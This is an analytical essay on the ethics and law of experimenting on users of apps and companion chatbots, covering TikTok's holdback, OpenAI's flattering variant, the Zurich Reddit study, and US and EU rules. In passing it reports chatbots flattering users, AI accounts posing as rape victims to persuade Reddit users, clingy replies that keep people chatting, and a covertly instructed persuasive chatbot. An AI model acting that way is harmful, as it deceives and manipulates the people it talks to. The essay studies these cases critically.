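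The alleged placebo tests at TikTok fail the first condition. Nobody would think it acceptable to give every user a reset button that did nothing, so giving one to a random half is not acceptable either. Meyer makes a similar argument about an imagined Facebook feed designed to swing an election. Facebook should not measure how well such a feed works, because it should not be trying to swing elections.

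The second condition is a version of equipoise, the real uncertainty that medical ethics usually requires before researchers assign patients at random. Polonioli and colleagues think the medical rule would exclude too many product tests, presumably because teams usually test a change in the hope that it is better. They propose calling a test unfair if clear evidence favors one version and most users would be indifferent to which they got. Taken literally, this would excuse TikTok if most users strongly preferred the safeguard, which is hardly what they intended. A more natural rule is that a test is fair if no clear evidence favors either version and most users wouldn't mind which they got.

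TikTok's holdback probably fails that rule. Equipoise is about what is better for the participants, not how many visits the company loses because of a safeguard, and TikTok had already given this safeguard to most users. TikTok may still have had real doubts about how well it worked, in which case a short test would have been reasonable. But with 15 million people in the control group, TikTok could have measured the effect on their feeds within days. Effects on mood might have taken months to appear, but nothing public suggests that TikTok looked for them.

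The claim of equipoise is easier to defend for HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. Medical ethicists usually look for uncertainty among experts as a group, so a few doubters don't rule out a trial. If OpenAI's testers formed their doubts only after HH had won the A/B test, those doubts were a reason not to release HH, but not a reason to avoid the test. Still, the test could not have settled the doubts, because it did not measure flattery. Meyer defends testing because it replaces guesswork with knowledge, and that defense applies only if the test can answer the question in doubt.

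Koko's test may also have been in equipoise, since GPT-3's drafts could have been better or worse than what untrained helpers wrote. It is harder to show that the test met Meyer's requirement of low risk, because the recipients were in distress.

Facebook's contagion study has the best claim to equipoise. According to Meyer, earlier studies had disagreed about whether friends' happy posts made people feel worse, their sad posts did, or neither had any effect. But Facebook hid emotional posts to see what would happen, not to choose between two feeds it might have given to everyone, so the argument that users could have got either version anyway is weaker here.

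### Whether a gradual release is any different

A defender of TikTok could point out that companies often release a safeguard in stages, which also leaves some people unprotected for a time. If TikTok had given the safeguard to 10% of its 150 million US users in the first month, 50% in the second and everyone from the third, users would have gone without it for a combined 17.5 million years. Half of them would have waited two months, longer than Chase Nasca spent in the control group. The holdback left 15 million people without the safeguard for up to a year, or at most 15 million years in total.

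The total time without protection therefore can't explain why the holdback is worse. The reason for the delay matters more. In a gradual release, the company checks at each stage whether the change is safe, and gives it to more users if it is. Meyer recommends this approach for some risky innovations, and notes that even then "someone has to go first". In the holdback, TikTok had already decided that the safeguard was fit for most users, and made the rest wait so that it could measure daily use. The same people also waited for the whole delay, which lasted up to a year. And if TikTok turned the safeguard off for people who already had it, as one account suggests, the holdback isn't comparable to a gradual release at all.

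### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

An experiment by academics shows that ethical review does not guarantee an acceptable test. People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there and counted the deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators.

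The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first kind, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also saw another model's guesses about the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. A researcher read each reply to check that it wasn't harmful.

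Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as real people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would stop trusting that they were debating humans, which could ruin the forum for everyone.

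Unlike most product tests, this study had gone to an ethics committee. The committee reviewed it in 2024 as one of four studies in a larger project, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025). The committee warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

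After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the committee promised to review studies more strictly and to contact online communities beforehand.

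Meyer had warned ten years earlier that review "isn't ethics magic", partly because boards seldom check what researchers do after approval. She also thought boards need members from outside the institution and members who are similar to the intended subjects. A forum moderator on the Zurich committee would probably have objected at once. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

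The study also fails Meyer's first condition. The researchers did not run the forum and had no right to post AI comments there, let alone comments written as if by rape victims. Users would not have received any version of these replies without the study. The worst-condition theory can explain the outrage without assuming that people dislike experiments in general.

OpenAI had studied the same question without deceiving anyone on the forum, by using a downloaded copy of the posts to test how persuasive its models were. This method can't show whether real people would change their minds, but the moderators cited it as a contrast with the Zurich study.

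If OpenAI had instead tested a more persuasive ChatGPT on its own users, probably no outside committee would have seen the plan and few people would have heard of it. ChatGPT's users chose a product they know is AI, while the people on Reddit thought they were talking to other humans, which is some reason to treat the cases differently. But that reason depends on deception and choice, not on whether a university ran the test. A company that posted the same comments would have wronged people just as much, and bad advice from a chatbot carries the same risk whether the test is for a journal or a product.

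### Where the two sides part

Both sides condemn placebo buttons and fake rape victims, and both want some outside review of riskier tests. They differ on what to compare a test with. Meyer mostly compares it with an untested release, which makes a low-risk test look good. boyd agrees that research and ordinary business deserve the same scrutiny, but she wants to scrutinize business more, while Meyer wants people to be less suspicious of research. For a companion chatbot used by teenagers, the right comparison may be a version that the company has already studied with volunteers, or no release at all. Meyer accepts that society should sometimes forbid untested changes. She adds that because A/B tests of digital products are quick and cheap, companies have a stronger duty to find out in advance what their products do.

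They also disagree about whether anything can replace a person's own consent, which no experiment could settle. Meyer thinks that if researchers can't ask the participants, they should ask people with less stake in the study to judge the risks. For someone who values autonomy above all, a committee can't decide on a stranger's behalf that they are willing to take part, even if it can show that the test is safe.

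Calo asks the more practical question of who decides which tests are acceptable. Even if everyone accepted Meyer's conditions, only a company's own staff would usually know how risky a test was and what evidence they already had. The public did not learn the stated reason for TikTok's holdback until more than four years after the test began.

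## What the law requires of companies that experiment on users

No U.S. federal law requires a company to get users' consent before an ordinary A/B test. The European Union requires consent only for tests of certain high-risk AI systems, which seldom include companion chatbots. Most rules that apply to product tests were written for other purposes, such as preventing deceptive business practices or protecting personal data.

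### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, requires informed consent and approval by a review board, with some exemptions. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Companies usually pay for their own product tests, so the rule doesn't bind them.

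According to the notes in Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), government officials suggested in 2011 that any institution with some federal funding for human research be required to apply the rule to all its studies. A 2015 proposal limited the extension to clinical trials, and the final version in 2017 dropped it. Even the 2011 plan would not have covered a company that took no federal research money.

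A second obstacle is the rule's definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A team that compares two versions of its own chatbot usually wants to know which one to release, not to discover something about people in general. Facebook's contagion study is different, because it tested a theory about emotions and was published in a scientific journal. Chai and Meta also published results from their tests, but publication doesn't determine whether a test counts as research. That depends on what the test was designed to do.

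Even if the rule applied, a review board could waive consent for a study that involves no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life. A test of button colors would easily qualify, but Koko would have had a harder time arguing that its GPT-3 test did.

### Maryland's statute

Maryland passed a law in 2002 that removes the funding limit. It requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where they would not otherwise apply (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, 2025). The law is still in force (Counsel Stack, *Maryland Statutes § 13-2002*, 2026).

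In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, argued that Facebook had broken this Maryland law with the contagion study, and that the dating site OkCupid had broken it by telling some poorly matched users that they were good matches. Both companies had users in Maryland, and neither had obtained informed consent or a review board's approval. The law entitles anyone to see a review board's minutes. Grimmelmann asked for them, but Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't reply, and he took this as an admission that neither had a board, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Facebook said that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland's law applied to its research.

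A weak point in the professors' reading is that Maryland's law still covers only studies designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The law drops the federal funding limit but borrows the federal definition of research, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* shows. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) argued that Facebook had wanted to improve its service and that calling a test "research" doesn't make it research in the legal sense. It added that, on the professors' reading, a blog that tried out two headlines or a company that ran a cola taste test might need a review board.

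The headline example shows why courts might hesitate to read the law broadly, but it doesn't refute the claim about the contagion study, because the study's paper presents a general finding about how moods spread. The claim would be much weaker against OpenAI's test of HH, because that test was meant to help choose the next version of ChatGPT.

The law also preserves the federal exemptions. In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that researchers in an exempt category could proceed without board review. But they need a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt, and under federal guidance, investigators should not make that decision about their own work. A company that accepted the law's authority would therefore need someone outside the product team to decide which of its tests are exempt.

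The law is also hard to enforce. Under the version in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general can ask a court to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. A court order is of limited use against a one-week test that nobody hears about until it is over. Doug Gansler, then Maryland's attorney general, promised to review the professors' complaint, but no enforcement action is known to have followed. It also remains untested whether a company in California conducts research "in Maryland" when some of its users live there.

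### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

Companies often point to the terms of service or privacy policy that users accepted. Accepting these does not meet the Common Rule's standard for informed consent. Grimmelmann and Henry made this point about Facebook in a 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook's policy did not describe the experiment or its risks, give a contact for questions or let people decline.

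Terms of service may still give a company permission to use people's data, and they make it harder for users to claim that the company hid the practice altogether. But users learn very little about what a particular test will do to them from a sentence about "testing" and "research" in a 9,000-word policy, the length of Facebook's in 2014.

### Hidden tests as unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by companies, however they are funded. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An omission can be deceptive in this way. Grimmelmann and Henry argued that failing to disclose an experiment is deceptive because people would want to know about it before deciding whether to use a service. They cited a survey in which 57% of respondents who had heard of the contagion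 study said they would not have wanted someone they cared about to be in it.

The argument is easiest to make where a company gives people a false impression. It is harder to make about an ordinary A/B test, because users know that apps change and many wouldn't care that half of them got a different menu. In one Facebook experiment that the letter describes, users could post certain links but their friends never saw them. The experiment affected 75 million links, and the users who posted them had reason to think they had shared something. If New York's account in its suit against TikTok is right, the app's dummy safety tools misled people about something more important.

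The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it misled no one. The agency has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People can't avoid a test they don't know about, so secrecy helps to satisfy the second condition. Grimmelmann and Henry also argued that a pure research project like the contagion study brings consumers no benefits to weigh against the risk.

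Injury is the hardest part to prove. The letter acknowledges that the FTC doesn't ordinarily treat an emotional effect as enough, although it does count unwarranted risks to health and safety. The contagion study had only a tiny effect on what users wrote. A chatbot that encouraged people to stop taking medication would be a much stronger case, but the FTC would need evidence of how it affected them. Companies seldom collect that evidence in their tests, and those that measure only engagement leave less of it for a regulator to find.

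The professors wanted the FTC to require Facebook to get informed consent from users, with exceptions like those in the Common Rule, and to have a review process independent of management. The agency is not known to have brought a case over the study.

### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Such orders let the FTC study an industry without pursuing a specific law enforcement action, as Tech Policy Press explains.

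The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines research to include A/B tests. For each product, it demands all research, regardless of date, on how the product relates to how often and how long people chat or to "negative impacts", which include the effects of excessive use. The company must give the number and ages of the people studied, the methods and the findings.

Other questions concern safety decisions. Companies must list every protective measure they considered or tested, before or after release, and explain why they rejected any. They must also describe how they judged the effect of these measures on "the User experience", and name the metrics and thresholds they used to approve each major version. The answers would reveal a choice like the one Facebook made after its "bad for the world" test.

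The order also calls for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the time spent by users in each age group. Only the heaviest 5% of users exceed the 95th percentile. These figures can show heavy use that an average would hide, but they wouldn't reveal harm to one user in a thousand.

In the item on research, the FTC doesn't ask whether the people studied had consented. It can publish confidential answers only in aggregated or anonymous form, so users might not learn which tests they had been in even from a full report.

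### The DETOUR Act

The most direct US attempt to regulate these experiments was the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced it in April 2019. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), that version would have banned "behavioral or psychological" experiments on users without informed consent.

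The last known version of the bill is the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023). It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period. These companies could not have divided users into groups for "covered research" until each user had seen a clear description and agreed. Accepting general terms of service would not have counted as agreement. Users under 17 could not have been included at all, because neither they nor their parents could have consented.

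The company would also have needed an independent review board with the power to reject or change the research. The company would have chosen the board, but would have had to give the FTC its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest. At least every 90 days, the company would have had to tell participants the general purpose of the research, and the public about any covered research meant to promote engagement. Users could have withdrawn later. If the company found that it lacked someone's consent and couldn't get it within two business days, it would have had to delete that person's data from the research or, failing that, stop the research.

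Those duties would have applied only to behavioral or psychological research with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". Facebook's contagion study fits that definition exactly. TikTok's holdback doesn't, because its purpose was to measure how a safeguard affected use. OpenAI could have argued that it designed HH to be more helpful and pleasant, not to manipulate anyone's emotions. Chai ran its tests to lengthen conversations and improve retention, and both Chai and Koko were probably too small for the bill to cover anyway. The bill might therefore have covered only one of the five cases.

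Critics thought an early version of the bill was too broad. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* called its goals laudable but its language ambiguous enough to let the agency "second guess every design decision". It warned that the broadest reading would make nearly all large websites presumptively illegal. The criticism covered the whole bill, which also restricted interfaces that trick people into giving up data or encourage compulsive use by children. The 2023 text required the FTC to write rules exempting trivial interface changes based on testing users' preferences, and protected companies that relied on those rules in good faith.

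Congress never passed any version of the bill. The 2023 version went to a committee and died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, according to BillTrack50. No later version is known.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some experiments. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before the systems go on the market. A company must get a national authority to approve its test plan, and must register the test. The test can run for six months and be extended once for another six. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.

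Article 61 requires the company to tell participants, before they agree, the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. The company has to document their consent and give them a copy.

These articles apply to the kinds of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to National Law Review include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A job applicant who helps test an unreleased hiring tool therefore has a right to informed consent, but someone who gets a new version of a companion chatbot usually doesn't. One exception could be a chatbot that infers emotions from a person's voice, because Annex III includes emotion recognition from biometric data.

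Amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The testing rules are in a separate chapter on innovation, which has a general start date of August 2, 2026, so the delay does not appear to affect them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique aims to distort people's behavior or has that effect, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability,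 or social or economic situation in a harmful way. The Act exempts much testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid these bans by calling a live variant an experiment.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most A/B tests. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, manipulative replies to users' goodbyes kept people talking for about a minute and a half, and that is hardly significant harm on its own. The ban would be easier to apply to a chatbot that repeatedly used such replies on a dependent user who was losing sleep, but a regulator would have to connect the replies to the harm.

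The 2026 amendments added two more bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Both took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, but neither concerns engagement. A more relevant rule requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. It is one of the transparency rules that have applied since August 2, according to the law firm COBALT (2026).

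### EU rules on data and platforms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every A/B test in the EU, because companies record what identifiable people do. A company needs a legal basis for using the data and must tell people what it will be used for. It can ask for consent, which has to be specific and freely given, so a general clause in the terms of service isn't enough. Alternatively, it can rely on its "legitimate interests", but it has to weigh these against users' interests and rights, and users can object.

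People reveal their health, sexuality or religion in conversations with chatbots. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, and a company that wants to analyze it for a product test will often need explicit consent. If the test is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must also assess that risk first. The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, but it doesn't give people a general right to refuse a new version of a product. Someone who agrees to have their messages analyzed hasn't necessarily agreed to use a chatbot that has been changed to flatter them.

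The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating the treatment itself. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their design affects people's mental wellbeing and children's rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce serious risks. They must do this every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also explain how they test their algorithms if a regulator asks. If TikTok repeated its holdback in Europe today, it would have to explain why it withheld a safeguard it had built against a known risk.

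The Act was written for services that carry other people's content. A companion chatbot that mostly generates its own replies doesn't clearly count as a platform, though a chatbot built into a social network is harder to separate from the network.

### Laws that regulate the outcome

Lawmakers can make companies responsible for the effects of their designs on people instead of regulating experiments. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The bill did not pass the House of Representatives in 2024, and the senators later reintroduced it. In June 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which contains most of KOSA and adds rules on AI chatbots and video games, but omits this duty of care. Carville reports that lawmakers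 removed it because of concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

On August 5, a day after the story about TikTok's holdback appeared, a Senate committee voted to advance KOSA with the duty of care intact. Neither bill is known to have become law since.

Blackburn said the duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. The duty wouldn't ban control groups, and a company could argue that measuring whether a safeguard works is part of taking care. But TikTok would have had trouble explaining how it was reasonable care to leave minors without the safeguard in order to measure daily use. The duty would also cover a variant after its release.

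Some states regulate companion chatbots directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. New York requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

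Washington's HB 2225, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, restricts designs more closely by targeting techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise or pretended distress when the user wants to leave. Such a law would apply whether a clingy reply came from an A/B test, a system prompt or the model's training.

### A hypothetical test of a warmer chatbot

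Suppose a chatbot company with 150 million monthly users gives a warmer personality to a million of them in the United States and the EU for four weeks. Half are adults and half are between 13 and 16. The company wants to know whether they come back more often, and tells nobody. The chatbot is text-only. The duties would look roughly like this:

| Rule | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | None, unless a federal agency funds or regulates the research | Same |
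| Maryland's statute | Consent and review only if the test counts as research | Same, with parents' permission usually needed |
| FTC Act | No deception or unfair risk of substantial injury | Same, though injury may be more likely |
| California's SB 243 | Procedure for suicidal users | Also reminders every three hours |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Also no harmful exploitation of their age |
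| GDPR | Legal basis and notice of purpose; often explicit consent for sensitive data | Same, with stronger protection for children |
| KOSA, if passed | None | Reasonable care to prevent compulsive use and other harms |
| DETOUR, had it passed | Consent and board approval if the warmth was designed to alter emotions | No participation in covered research |

In most of the United States, the company could start the test without anyone's permission, and a 14-year-old in the test would have little more legal protection than an adult. In the EU, the company would first have to justify using the conversations, and might have to ask for users' consent to analyze sensitive ones. In either place, users might not be told that their chatbot had been made warmer to bring them back.

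Small changes to the test would change the answer. If the company told users that it had made the chatbot warmer for their wellbeing, when its aim was to increase return visits, the FTC could call that deceptive. If the warmer version pleaded with teenagers not to log off, the company would, from January, risk breaking Washington's law. If a federally funded university helped design the test in order to publish a finding about loneliness, its review board would have to decide whether the university was engaged in human research. Cornell's board did not review the contagion study because it decided that the university was not.

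## Ways to run tests that limit harm

A company that wants to test a warmer chatbot can do more than the law requires, and it can take some of the most useful precautions before assigning users to groups.

### Sorting tests by risk

A large company runs too many tests to examine each one closely, so it needs a quick way to separate minor changes, such as a new button color, from changes that need more review, such as a new personality for an AI product. Facebook set up a process for sorting its studies after the outcry over its contagion study. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) explains that employees had to propose every study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve a test of a button's size or color. A study of a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or of a deeply personal topic went to a panel of five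 experts.

These criteria could miss the warmer chatbot, because it would go to users of all ages and the test's stated topic, return visits, doesn't sound personal. Criteria based on what people use the product for and how much of it the change affects would be safer. A company could therefore have the panel review every change to a model's weights or system prompt.

Polonioli and colleagues suggest also considering whether both versions maximize the same thing. If they do, the test usually makes an existing harm or benefit a little larger or smaller. If the new version maximizes something else, such as years spent on the platform instead of likes, the effects are harder to predict. By this criterion, OpenAI's April 2025 update needed extra care because it added a new reward signal.

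### Trying the variant before users see it

The company can run the warmer model on a fixed set of difficult conversations and score its replies. These offline evaluations put no users at risk. OpenAI's standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies for future models.

A model can pass one of these tests and do badly on another. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored much better than GPT-4o on sycophancy. But in more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the August version met OpenAI's standard only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October update. On emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so these percentages don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

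Experts don't always agree on what a good reply is, either. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Evaluations catch only the problems a company tests for, and HH was not tested for flattery.

A small pilot with recruited participants can reveal problems nobody was looking for. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how people respond to relationship advice from chatbots that know personal details about them (*Tailored to you*, 2026). Before the main trial of 992 people, they ran a two-day pilot with 119, mainly to check the software. When they read the conversations, they found that the model sometimes made them more emotional. They changed the model's instructions and ran more pilots inside the company to check that the change had worked.

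A pilot of this size can find common problems but not rare ones. If none of 119 people has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be about 2.5%. (When something happens to none of $n$ people, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$.)

### Leaving vulnerable people out

The company could exclude minors and people in distress from the test, but it has to identify them first. It may know only the age a user typed in, and distress is harder to detect than age.

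Suppose a million users are due to enter the test and 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% a week. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would exclude 560 of the 700, along with about 10,000 people who show no such signs. That many false alarms would make a count of crises far too high, but they matter little when the detector is only used to exclude people from a test, because the company can run the test without those 10,000 users. It can therefore make this detector more sensitive than one it uses for counting. The test will still include people who hide their distress and people who become distressed after it starts.

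The company should use conversations from before the test to decide whom to exclude. If the software drops people from the results as they become distressed, the results will leave out the users who would have revealed that a variant is harmful. The company should return anyone who gets worse to the old version at once, but it must still count that person as a bad outcome.

If the company excludes these people from a test, it also won't learn how they react to the new version, so it should keep them on the old version until it has studied the new one with volunteers from the same group.

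### Who reviews the plan

The year before Facebook published its contagion study, *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) proposed that companies review their own research on consumers. A government agency or the industry would first commission a report on the ethics of such research. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering, and give it fixed rules. The committee could quickly approve projects clearly intended to benefit consumers, but would look harder at others, such as a study of how many commercials moviegoers will sit through before they demand a refund.

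Calo thought university-style review would be too slow for companies. He called his proposal a thought experiment and conceded that it would be "rife with opportunities to pervert and game the system". But he expected companies to benefit too, because a committee could spot a scandal in advance and might give them some protection from regulators. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* quotes his later view that Facebook "would have fared better" with such a board, since it would have had fixed criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study.

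The weak point is that well-intended tests get a fast track. OpenAI intended HH to be more helpful, and TikTok built its safeguard to protect people, so a committee might have quickly approved both tests. Whether a test gets the fast track should depend on what could go wrong.

Facebook's panel came close to what Calo had in mind. According to Jackman, research could begin only when all five members agreed that the benefits were clear and that the company had dealt with the possible downsides. The panel often consulted other experts, some from outside Facebook. But Jackman doesn't mention the panel publishing its decisions or telling users about approved studies. Matt Motyl's account of ranking experiments on people who had "no idea" covers 2019 to 2023, when this process should have been in place, but it is unclear whether the panel saw any of those experiments.

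Polonioli and colleagues favor review boards that include both employees and outsiders, because employees have conflicts of interest and outsiders may be too slow. If the outsiders took too long, the employees could approve a test on their own, provided they all agreed. This would prevent long delays, but it would also give the company a reason to let the outsiders miss their deadline. The outsiders also need the right expertise. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study in which only 6% of institutional review boards had adequate tools for judging internet research.

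AI companies have parts of such a system. An internal ethics board approved Akbulut and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind, but that was a research project with recruited participants. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions two groups that advise the company, a Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians. There is no public sign that either group has to approve A/B tests, or that any AI company sends its product tests to a board with outside members.

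### Asking and telling

A company can inform people about its tests in several ways:

| Method | What users learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each test | The purpose and risks, before they join | Frequent requests become as easy to ignore as cookie banners |
| General opt-in panel | That they will get experimental versions, but not which ones or when | Volunteers may differ from other users |
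| Opt-out | That the company runs tests, if they notice the setting | Most people never change a default |
| Public log of tests | What the company tested and found | Few users will read it, and it may appear after the test |
| Debriefing | That they were in a test, and which version they had | Any harm has already happened |

Polonioli and colleagues generally prefer explicit consent. They would accept an opt-out for low-risk tests, and debriefing alone only where the risk is minimal and asking first isn't feasible. A test of a warmer chatbot that people confide in doesn't meet that standard. They also suggest that companies write an "A/B Test Card" for each experiment, a short document that answers 15 questions about, for example, the hypothesis, consent, vulnerable users and plans for stopping. Published cards would make a good public log. OpenAI has made a narrower promise to announce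 even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which covers releases but not the tests before them.

Asking people once to join a general test panel burdens them less than asking them repeatedly, and OpenAI's promised opt-in phase was a version of this idea. Members should be able to leave easily. Polonioli and colleagues note that some users of experimental versions of apps have complained that they couldn't leave.

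Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out partway. They explained the purpose of the study, told each person which version they had used and offered to delete their data. A company that copies this should count the deletion requests in each group. If people who had a bad experience are more likely to ask for deletion, the remaining data will make the variant look safer than it was.

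### Two experiments with recruited users

Two studies from November 2026 show how much researchers can learn from people who have agreed to take part.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift its users' politics by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After at least four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fit naturally. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and at the end 632 of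 them had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden instruction had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in that group.

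A side result matters more for product tests, because a company that tracked only usage would have missed it. People in the hidden-instruction group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much. But in the final survey, they were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant.

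Participants gave informed consent, but it was incomplete. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The listed disclosures don't include the study's subject or the hidden instruction. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. Its ethics statement doesn't mention debriefing.

Debriefing would have been especially useful after a pilot in July 2026. The researchers randomly gave 4,423 people a chatbot that either discussed social media and mental health even-handedly or argued that social media was good for mental health. The one-sided version was told not to bring up any harms unprompted, but to drop its argument if the user seemed distressed. It moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.10 three weeks after the pilot and had almost disappeared by nine weeks. A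 short message at the end could have told the people who used it that they had heard only one side.

In the other study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, participants knew what they were being asked to do. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest, the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers had the control group stop for a day, rather than not at all, partly so that fewer of its members would drop out.

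Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would usually have got from AI. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

Participants in the study knew how long they had to go without AI, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day control group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the control group $5.71, which may help explain the gap. But the study measured loneliness, social support and time spent with other people, which a company can't measure from its usage data. A company could use the same surveys to compare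 a warmer chatbot with its existing one.

### Whether volunteers can stand in for other users

Both studies relied on volunteers, who may differ from other people. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Republicans made up 16% of the people in the main experiment but 31% of registered voters in the three states. The participants were also more likely to vote. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join the other study, so it probably excluded the users who would have found it hardest to stop.

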